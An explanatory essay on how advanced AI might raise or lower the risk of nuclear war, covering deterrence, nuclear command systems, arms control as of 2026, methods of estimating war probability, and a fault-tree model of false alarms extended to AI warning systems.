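# How advanced AI could affect the risk of nuclear war and other technological catastrophes

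## Nuclear deterrence and the ways it can fail

A technological catastrophe is a human-made disaster, made possible by technology, that kills a very large number of people. Nuclear war is the standard example. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could make such disasters more or less likely, and specialists disagree about the net effect, often because they have different uses of AI in mind. They also disagree about how many deaths count as "very large", so a probability estimate means little without a stated threshold.

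An engineered pandemic fits the definition because it starts in a laboratory, where someone alters or builds a pathogen to spread more easily or kill more often than its natural relatives, and it then spreads far beyond the first victims. Attacks on infrastructure are a borderline case because it is uncertain whether any attacker could keep the power off long enough to cause a catastrophe. Cutting the power kills few people at once, but water pumps, hospitals and fuel depots need electricity, and an outage lasting weeks across a large region could kill a great many people through thirst, cold and untreated illness.

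So far, only states own nuclear weapons, unlike pathogens and malicious software. A rival can threaten a state's cities and government in return, and most of the effort to prevent nuclear war has relied on that threat.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening to retaliate. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each respond to an all-out attack by destroying the attacker's society too, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper for the think tank RAND, stress that both superpowers hoped to escape this condition and that neither could build a whole strategy on it. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, where Soviet conventional forces were stronger, but a threat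 to start a war that would destroy the United States was hard to believe. American planners therefore prepared retaliation scaled to the provocation, and built a very large arsenal to make the promise credible. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, reckoned that 5 percent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that the Europeans needed 95 percent to feel reassured. The same arsenal alarmed Soviet leaders, who suspected the Americans of wanting the means to strike first.

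Retaliation deters only if the weapons that would carry it out survive the attack. If one state can destroy all of its rival's launchers in a single strike, the rival's threat to retaliate is empty, and its leaders know it. In a crisis they have a reason to fire before they lose their weapons, and the stronger state, expecting this, has a reason to fire even earlier. If each side can absorb a first strike and still hit back, which strategists call second-strike capability, neither gains by rushing to fire. This is why the United States, Russia and China put warheads on submarines and mobile launchers once missiles had become accurate enough to destroy fixed silos. Survival matters more than numbers, so a few submarines that nobody can find may deter better than hundreds of missiles at known locations.

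Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or to build up arms quickly. Geist and Lohn divide it by time scale. The best deterrent to a surprise attack outside a crisis is the threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation. In a crisis like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, they call the same readiness to retaliate "a recipe for disaster", because leaders move forces to send signals that an adversary can misread. Over the longer run, stability requires that neither side can gain an advantage that would justify an arms race. A measure that helps on one time scale can do harm on another, so it is hard to call any technology simply stabilizing.

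Stability depends as much on what states believe about their nuclear forces as on the forces themselves. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin (2019) defines stability by states' confidence that no adversary could undermine their deterrent by nuclear, conventional or cyber means. A government whose submarines are safe from attack may still behave dangerously if it doubts that they are.

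### Warning and decision time

A state can also protect its ability to retaliate by launching its weapons before incoming warheads land. To do this, it needs warning from its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that detect an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces.

In the American and Russian systems, the first sign of an attack would normally come from satellites, whose infrared sensors can detect the heat of a rising missile's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later, once they have climbed above the horizon, and provide an independent check because they work on a different physical principle. Officers at a warning center compare the evidence, look for an innocent explanation such as a space launch or a faulty sensor, and judge how confident they are.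 If the threat still looks real, they bring the leader into an emergency conference with military commanders, who describe the attack and the possible responses. The leader chooses a response and confirms it with a code, and the order goes out to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15 minutes. Detection, assessment, the conference and the transmission of the order all use up part of that time. The time left for leaders between a warning and the last moment at which they could launch before impact is called decision time, and it may be under ten minutes.

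Launch on warning means firing on sensor evidence before incoming weapons arrive. Launch under attack, in the stricter usage, means waiting for firmer proof, from a second kind of sensor or the first explosions, then firing before the attack destroys the force. Many writers use the terms interchangeably. A state can instead ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. That leaves time to check whether the attack is real, but it appeals only to a government that trusts its second-strike capability.

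Russia's Sarmat, a heavy missile that sits in a fixed silo, shows how a government can respond to doubt about whether its weapons would survive an attack. Russia ordered it out of fear that American technology would expose its mobile missiles. But Geist and Lohn judged that the silo would probably not survive a surprise attack unless a planned defense system protected it. Depending on such a missile is close to adopting launch under attack, and it puts Russian leaders under pressure to fire first in a crisis. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), reports that Sarmat is now more than eight years behind schedule, but Russia's fear for its mobile missiles remains.

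### Three routes to nuclear war

A deliberate nuclear war begins when a leader who understands the situation decides to use nuclear weapons. Their only wartime use so far was deliberate. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

An inadvertent war is one that a state starts because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. There was a near miss in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

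Accidental or unauthorized use occurs when a weapon explodes or a crew launches it without a decision by anyone with the authority to order its use. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. A single explosion would not itself be a war, but it could lead to inadvertent war if a government mistook it for the start of an attack.

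The different ways deterrence can fail call for different remedies. Better sensors reduce false alarms but don't stop a leader who wants to strike. Locks and codes prevent unauthorized launch. Letting field commanders fire when they lose contact with the capital makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes unauthorized use easier.

Real crises would combine these routes. Geist and Lohn consider a state that threatens an adversary's nuclear forces with precise conventional weapons. The adversary might use its nuclear weapons because it fears losing them, or in revenge for a failed disarming strike. The crisis might also cause an accident. A leader who fires for fear of being disarmed does so deliberately, though perhaps because of a false belief. Conventional attacks of roughly this kind have already happened. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation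 risks* (2026), India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles in May 2025, although both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. One restrained outcome is weak evidence about how the next crisis would end, especially if leaders have less time to think.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles, about 130 more than a year earlier, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads.

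New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The treaty's expiry also ended the official declarations from which outsiders had learned how many warheads each side deployed.

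The United States now wants arms control that includes China. China has consistently refused, saying that its arsenal is much smaller. It had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and SIPRI finds that its arsenal is growing faster than any other. Even 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the Russian or American stockpile. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, writes of three nuclear "peers" and doubts that the superpower treaties can serve as a model for them. The word "peers" is premature by warhead count but fits land-based intercontinental missiles better, since China could have as many of those as Russia or the United States by the end of the decade.

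Wider diplomacy has done little better. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers that have joined commit to pursuing disarmament. In May 2026, the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), disagreement over Iran blocked the last attempts at a text. A reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons had already been dropped from the draft.

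In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, in a short four-point declaration published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, Reuters noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three countries already had such a dialogue with Britain and France, begun in 2010, but the Arms Control Association sees no tangible results from it.

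### Four roles for AI

The modern debate about AI and nuclear war starts with Geist and Lohn's paper, which drew on three workshops in 2017, and the SIPRI volume that Boulanin edited. The workshop participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could damage strategic stability, but not on how. SIPRI's contributors worried most about armed forces adopting brittle systems without understanding their limits. Both publications gave little weight to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. That is harder to justify now that leading technologists warn they could be close to automating AI research. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) discusses this warning.

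AI could affect nuclear deterrence as a component of nuclear systems, a weapon against them, an adviser to leaders, and a technology that states compete for. Arguments about one of these roles often do not apply to the others.

Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Because of secrecy, analysts can only assume that its uses are modest, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance and running training simulators. Using AI for early warning would be more consequential. Messmer argues that software able to recognize patterns faster than people could give leaders more time to decide. But it could also report an attack that isn't happening, and there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train it on. AI can also steer weapons. In 2015 Russia revealed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea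 drone that would find its own way around American defenses. Geist and Lohn think the Russians probably conceived it as a last resort for retaliation, while Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

AI could help an attacker find nuclear-armed mobile launchers and submarines in masses of sensor data, or break into nuclear command networks. At the RAND workshops, one group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an adversary's launchers. Another group, which included a prominent machine learning researcher, replied that the adversary could learn to fool the software. Whether the tracking works may matter less for stability than it seems, because, as Geist and Lohn point out, a rival only has to believe in a tracking system to feel threatened by it. They add that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does.

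An AI adviser with no connection to the launchers would interpret an adversary's actions and suggest responses. If it were reliable, it could reduce human error in the conditions where people reason worst. But an enemy might corrupt its training data or feed it false inputs, and leaders might trust it too much. The Arms Control Association considers leaders under stress vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It also warns that an algorithm's list of options may leave out a creative way to end a crisis. Requiring a human to make the final decision does not remove this problem, since the human would be choosing from that list.

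Competition to lead in AI could raise the risk of war even if nobody connected AI to nuclear weapons. Putin said in September 2017 that the country leading in AI would eventually rule the world, and Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, thought that other powers were reasoning similarly. A government that took this idea literally and saw a rival about to gain a permanent lead might consider preventive war, attacking now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. More accurate sensors and firmer human control over launch would not remove this motive.

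## What the probability of nuclear war means and how it is estimated

To claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely is to compare the probability of nuclear war with and without AI, and nobody has measured either. Existing estimates come from the historical record, models and surveys, and they often describe different events over different periods.

### Rates, probabilities and conditions

A probability belongs to an event and a period, such as a nuclear war before 2045. A rate is the number of events to expect per unit of time. If the rate λ stays constant and one war does not affect the chance of another, the probability of at least one war within t years is

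P = 1 − exp(−λt)

where exp(−λt) is the chance of getting through all t years without a war. Over a single year a small rate and the matching probability are almost equal, so people say "1% a year" for both. Over longer periods they separate. A rate of 1% a year means a 10% chance of war within a decade, 39% within 50 years and 63% within a century. Even 0.1% a year comes to almost 10% in a century. If the rate varies, the sum of the yearly rates takes the place of λt, and a few very dangerous years can outweigh decades of calm.

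A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another happens. In the autumn of 2022, American intelligence reportedly estimated a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The 50% was the chance given encirclement, not the overall chance of nuclear use. If encirclement had a 10% chance, the probability of nuclear use by this route was 5%. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), cites the Kherson episode as evidence that such estimates influence policy.

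### Estimates from history

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The simplest way to turn that into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of nuclear war, and assumes beforehand that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible (a uniform prior). If nuclear war occurred in s of the past n years, the probability of one in the next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With none in 81 years, this is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

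Few people would accept the uniform prior as a starting point, since it gives even odds that the yearly chance of nuclear war exceeds 50%. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1. It changes the formula to (s + ½)/(n + 1), which yields about 0.6%, half the previous estimate from the same evidence. Both estimates are imprecise. Under the uniform prior, the middle 90% of plausible yearly values runs from about 0.06% to 3.6%.

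The bigger problem is the assumption that the years are alike. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an example of what goes wrong when this assumption is false. Applied to human lives, Laplace's rule gives a 10-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old a higher chance, 81/82. We reject this result because we know about ageing. The years since 1945 also differ from one another, because the number of nuclear states, the size of their arsenals and the quality of their warning systems have all changed.

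The record of conventional war provides some support for a constant rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fits a model with an unchanging rate to the wars of 1823 to 2003 and finds that most simulated histories contain a quiet stretch at least as long as the one after 1940. Under that model, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century. But very large wars are so rare that a change in their rate could easily go unnoticed, and the model does not separate nuclear wars from others.

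Counting past crises instead of years doesn't help much in estimating the probability of nuclear war. Steward's 2017 paper for the US Air Force, *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, lists three crises in which nuclear war was a credible prospect: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War of 1999. If each had a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war, there was still a 73% chance that none would. Steward concludes that one cannot tell from the record whether to expect a nuclear war once a century or once in 10,000 years.

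A subtler objection is that people can observe only a past that left someone alive to observe it. Suppose a catastrophe had probability P of happening over some past period, and probability Q of leaving survivors if it did. By Bayes' theorem, people studying that period afterwards will find a catastrophe in it with probability PQ/(1 − P + PQ). With P at 50% and Q at 10%, that is only 9%, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the risk had been low. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) develops this argument for disasters such as supervolcanoes. It matters less for nuclear wars that most people would survive. A war that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, so the absence of such wars is real evidence that the risk was low, and much stronger evidence than the absence of a war that would have ended civilization.

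Near misses could add to the data, but historians disagree about how near they were. Lewis and colleagues (2014), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, conclude that the world has been lucky and that individuals several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviews 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were prudent and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. Both accounts credit human judgment, so the main question is whether a different person in the same position would have acted the same way, which is seldom clear from the documents.

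If each of those 49 episodes had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in nuclear war, the world had only an 8% chance of getting through them all. At 1 in 100 the chance was 61%, and at 1 in 1,000 it was 95%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against a risk as high as 1 in 20 per episode, but it is not enough to settle whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that governments still classify some of the evidence, so the true number of close calls is probably higher.

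The engineer Martin Hellman takes a more intuitive approach. A risk of 1% a day is plainly too high, because few people would then expect to survive the year, and one in a million a year seems plainly too low. Hellman moves both bounds inward by factors of ten until neither is easy to rule out, and arrives at roughly 1% a year, give or take a factor of ten. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a US National Academies study ordered by Congress, describes the method as worth investigating but notes that it has had little testing.

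### What experts and forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The participants were 110 experts, each with at least five years' relevant experience or two years and a graduate degree, and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The main question was the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Participants typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires and explained their forecasts in writing.

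The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. If the risk is spread evenly over about 20 years, these equal roughly 0.26% and 0.05% a year. Answers varied widely within each group, especially among the experts, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%. The median answer in a separate sample of 401 members of the public was 10%.

These rates are well below the ones from Laplace's rule, partly because the 81-year record covers any use of nuclear weapons in war, and a limited nuclear war might kill far fewer than 10 million people. Some of the less worried participants argued that killing 10 million people would require an extensive exchange aimed at major cities.

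It is unclear whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within six months, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast rare political events well over a 20-year horizon. Experts know the subject better, but those with more experience did not give consistently higher or lower forecasts. Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the median expert's answer. Among experts, the third who guessed worst had a median of 25% for their own forecasts, compared with 2% for the third who guessed best. This might favor the lower figure, though predicting colleagues' answers is a different skill from predicting a war. The survey was in English and drew few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, whose governments greatly affect the risk.

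Earlier surveys used other thresholds, and Williams and colleagues list several. The Forecasting Research Institute gives more detail on its 2022 tournament, in which participants argued in teams before finalizing their forecasts.

| Respondents | Event | Median | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
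| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| 13 nuclear experts, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million killed, by 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |
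| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million killed, by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The highest rate is more than 40 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions, since a single nuclear attack is far more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity. The period covered by the 2005 forecast passed without an attack, but the forecast implied an 80% chance of that outcome, so it hasn't been refuted. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters disagreed about which past events to use as a starting point. Most counted zero past catastrophes, others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, and one team noted that the choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

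There are few newer estimates. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. A later article based on the 2024 survey repeats the medians of 5% and 1%; it was the subject of a Harvard seminar that the Belfer Center lists as *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Forecasters now also work during crises. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes forecasts on India and Pakistan, and on Israel and Iran, that reached decision makers within 12 hours. Forecasting has a better record over such short periods, but the results are of little use for judging the risk as far ahead as 2045. The 2024 survey predates India's strikes on Pakistani bases in May 2025 and the end of New START.

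### How conflict changes the forecasts

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how their forecast of catastrophe by 2045 would change if they knew that a particular event would occur by 2030. The table gives the median answers. "Fighting" means more than 500 deaths in one year.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (experts) | Change in forecast (experts) | Chance of event (superforecasters) | Change in forecast (superforecasters) |
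|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–US fighting | 5% | ×3.1 | 1.8% | ×2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | ×3 | 5.5% | ×1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | ×2.3 | 19% | ×1.9 |
| US–China fighting | 10% | ×1.8 | 6% | ×2 |
| India–Pakistan fighting | 20% | ×1.4 | 6.5% | ×1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | ×1.5 | 30% | ×1.2 |

A war between Russia and the United States has the largest multiplier, but an invasion of Taiwan accounts for more of the experts' total because they think it is much more likely. If Taiwan is invaded, the forecast rises from 5% to 11.5% (5% × 2.3). With a 25% chance of invasion, futures that include one contribute about 2.9 of the 5 percentage points. The other 2.1 points come from the 75% of futures without an invasion, where the chance of catastrophe is about 2.8%. The forecast with an invasion is therefore about four times the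 forecast without one. The multiplier in the table is only 2.3 because it is relative to the 5% baseline, which already includes the possibility of invasion. These figures are rough, since only 36 experts answered the Taiwan question and medians from different groups may not be consistent with each other.

The multipliers are not causal effects. News of fighting between Russia and the United States would also reveal that their leaders were more willing to take risks than most people had believed, and a forecaster should account for that. Some events, including the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon, left the median forecast unchanged. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after such an accident, reasoning that it might frighten governments into acting.

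### What such numbers can support

Kwong and colleagues tried to forecast escalation step by step. In three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China, 36 specialists and forecasters considered fictional crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of moving from one stage to the next: 100 more deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and finally a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants could also add routes that skipped stages.

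For one of the China scenarios, estimates of the probability of an attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Kwong and colleagues note that the people who gave the smallest values probably all meant "practically impossible", but they still found serious disagreement after setting the extremes aside. They could not tell whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous. They attribute the spread to real disagreement about how escalation works, not to an artifact of forecasting. But the method probably explains some of it. Someone who assigns 10% to each of the five steps ends at one in 100,000, while someone who assigns 1% ends at one in 10 billion, so a tenfold difference at each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference at the end.

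Some results were more consistent across the three workshops. In each, the estimates implied a 40% to 45% probability that, if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before the crisis had killed another 100 people. Early alerts are therefore a plausible target for prevention, even if nobody knows the overall risk. Kwong and colleagues want forecasters to quote at most one significant figure, or only an order of magnitude, and intelligence agencies to show leaders the range of individual estimates behind a consensus.

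The National Academies committee was more doubtful about overall figures and called their relevance to policy unclear. It saw more promise in narrow problems, such as whether a command network works as intended, which engineers can break down with fault trees. It also suggested that decision makers may find relative risks more useful than absolute ones. But a government weighing the cost of a measure also needs to know the absolute risk, because halving the chance of catastrophe by 2045 removes 2.5 percentage points if the median expert is right and 0.5 if the median superforecaster is.

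### What it means for AI to raise the risk

AI raises the risk of nuclear war if such a war is more likely over a stated period with some use of AI than in a stated comparison world. That might be a world in which AI stops improving, armed forces keep it out of nuclear systems, or only a rival adopts it. An AI warning system could look dangerous compared with careful human analysts but safer than the aging equipment it would replace. Two people who agree on every fact about such a system can still disagree about whether it raises the risk if they are comparing it with different alternatives.

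Whether AI raises or lowers the risk can also depend on the period considered. The experts' rate of 0.26% a year gives about a 5.1% chance of catastrophe over 20 years. If AI doubled that rate for five years, while armed forces learned to use it, the risk over those five years would be 2.6% instead of 1.3%. If AI then kept the rate at half its original level for the next 15 years, the 20-year risk would be 4.4%, lower than without AI. If the rate merely returned to its original level after the first five years, the 20-year risk would be 6.3%.

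The difference must also be caused by AI. Governments may rush AI into their nuclear forces because they already expect a war, in which case the use of AI and the risk of war would rise together even if AI added nothing to the risk. Williams and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in the policy part of their survey by telling participants to consider only a measure's effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states.

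If the probability of a catastrophe is 0.26% a year, the chance of going 81 years without one is 81%. At double that rate, the chance is still 66%, so even decades without a catastrophe would reveal little about whether AI had doubled the risk. Evidence about AI's effect has to come from events frequent enough to count, such as false alarms.

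## Inadvertent war and a model of false alarms

False alarms of missile attack are common. Between 1977 and 1983, American officers handled 43 to 255 low-level alarms a year, none of which led to a launch. An alarm can start a war only if several safeguards fail in turn. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, estimated how often such a war would happen between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a tool engineers developed for systems such as nuclear power plants.

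### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a disaster back to its possible causes, which are joined by gates. The failure above an AND gate happens only if everything below it happens, while any one cause is enough at an OR gate. For example, a car loses all braking only if both the foot brake and the handbrake fail, so those two failures meet at an AND gate. The foot brake failure has an OR gate beneath it, because either leaking fluid or worn pads would disable the brake. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, if they are small, roughly add at an OR gate.

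Because of this multiplication, a second safeguard can greatly reduce risk. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) describes a 1985 calculation by Marsh for a launch policy that requires alarms from both satellites and radar. If each system gave about one false alarm a year, both would give one within the 27-minute flight time of a Soviet missile only once in about 20,000 years.

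That figure depends on the alarms being independent. Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016) that comparing satellites with radar cannot screen out a fault elsewhere in the system, such as the computer chip failure that falsely indicated a Soviet attack in 1980. It also doesn't help with a real event that looks like an attack on both, such as the launch of a long-range missile with a conventional warhead.

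### Three conferences

Barrett and colleagues based their tree on the procedure at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. A report from one sensor system triggers a Missile Display Conference, in which operators look for an innocent explanation. If a second sensor system confirms the report, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president and the secretary of defense, who decide whether to launch.

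The 43 to 255 alarms a year were Missile Display Conferences. In each of the same seven years, NORAD held either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. The United States is not known to have held a Missile Attack Conference. Russia reached the equivalent stage in January 1995, when its radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile. President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorize a launch, but Russian satellites found no further missiles. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews.

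The standard of evidence is lower in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a historian of nuclear command, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already points to a possible attack, so a warning from one sensor could be enough. Officers were also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. The fault tree therefore has an extra branch for crises, in which a low-level alarm that nobody can explain in time may go to the leaders.

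### The equations and their inputs

The annual rate of inadvertent war, λ, is a sum over types of alarm:

λ = Σᵢ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

Here xᵢ is the number of alarms of type i per year, and each p is the probability of the next step toward a launch, given the steps before it. The sum represents the OR gates and the products represent the AND gates. For a low-level alarm in a crisis, the steps are that a crisis is under way, the alarm remains unexplained, officers pass it up to the leaders, and the leaders launch.

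Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to explain an alarm follows an exponential distribution. The share still unresolved when the decision time runs out is then

exp(−w / y)

where w is the decision time and y is the mean resolution time. In their supplement, Barrett and colleagues put y between 1 and 6 minutes, most likely 3.5. The table applies that value to their most likely decision times under launch on warning, when the clock starts with the first sensor.

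| Apparent attack | Decision time | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles fired at the United States | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles fired at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles fired at the United States | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles fired at Russia | About 0 | Nearly 100% |

The model uses an annual chance of a crisis between 0 and 6%. The most likely value is 2%, or one crisis in 50 years, which is the rate if only the Cuban missile crisis counts. Crises in the model last 13 to 30 days, so at the most likely rate one is under way about 0.1% of the time.

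The evidence is weakest for the probability that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues start from a uniform prior, as in Laplace's rule, and update it with the number of times a leader has faced such an alarm and held back. They found one case in calm times, Yeltsin's, which gives an average launch probability of one in three. They found no case during a crisis, so the average there stays at one in two.

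### Results, and why they exceed the experts' forecasts

Barrett and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The median annual probability of inadvertent war was 0.9% and the mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that no leader would launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. Crises thus contribute about half of the mean risk, although they take up a tiny fraction of the time.

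An annual probability of 0.9% adds up to about 17% over 20 years, more than three times the median of 5% in the expert survey. The survey figure would be expected to be higher, because it covers every route to nuclear war between any states, while the model covers one route between two states. The survey counted only wars that kill more than 10 million people, but this threshold probably explains little of the gap, because a leader who believes that an all-out attack has begun is unlikely to reply with a small one.

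The assumed launch probabilities probably explain more. If a leader in calm times would launch on one false alarm in 30 rather than one in three, that part of the risk would fall by a factor of ten. If a leader would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median risk is 0.3% a year, or about 6% over 20 years, which is close to the experts' figure. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about whether a leader would believe a warning of a surprise attack when there was no crisis. Bereanu, who expected missile flight times to keep shrinking, concluded from an older model that nuclear war was certain to happen eventually. Baum criticizes that model for assuming that an unresolved alarm always leads to a launch. Petrov and Yeltsin both held back before they knew whether the alarm was false.

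Barrett and colleagues also think their estimates of how often crises and nuclear terrorism occur are probably too high, but their model leaves out many possible failures, which could make the total too low. Their alarm counts were 30 years old in 2013, because NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. They note that 37 years without an inadvertent war would justify rejecting a best estimate above 8% a year, but few people would propose a figure that high. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single value.

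### Adding AI to the model

AI could change almost every term in the equation, sometimes for the worse. In an illustrative example, false alarms reach leaders 0.4 times a year and 1% of them lead to a launch, so the risk of inadvertent war is 0.4% a year. An AI system then filters out half of the alarms. If leaders respond to the rest as before, the risk falls to 0.2%. But if they trust the new system so much that they launch on 3% of its alarms, the risk rises to 0.6%. The system reduces the risk only if the share of alarms that lead to a launch stays below 2%, double its original level. A system that removes 90% of the alarms reduces the risk as long as that share rises less than tenfold.

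Some increase in trust would be reasonable. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year and the warning system always detects one. The chance that a given alarm is real is then about 0.25% with 0.4 false alarms a year, and about 0.5% with 0.2. If leaders' readiness to launch grew in proportion to this chance, their launch share would double, which is the break-even point. Risk would rise if leaders trusted the system more than its improvement justified, which automation bias could cause them to do.

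The launch share can also rise without any change in trust. Suppose that half of the original alarms are too implausible for anyone to launch on, while the convincing half lead to a launch 2% of the time. An AI filter that removes only the implausible half cuts the number of alarms by 50% but raises the launch share from 1% to 2%, so the risk stays at 0.4%. A drop in alarms after the software is introduced would therefore be poor evidence of safety. AI could also lower the launch share if it gave leaders a sound reason to doubt an alarm. At 0.2 alarms a year and a launch share of 0.5%, the risk would be 0.1%.

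Decision time has a similar break-even point. Suppose, again for illustration, that leaders have 10 minutes and that alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve. About 5.7% of alarms are still unresolved at the deadline. If AI halves the mean resolution time, the share falls to 0.3%. But if decision time also halves, because of faster weapons or a military that acts more quickly, the share returns to 5.7%. If decision time falls to 4 minutes, the share rises to about 10%. The share depends on the ratio of decision time to mean resolution time, so faster analysis helps only if it cuts resolution time by a larger percentage than decision time falls.

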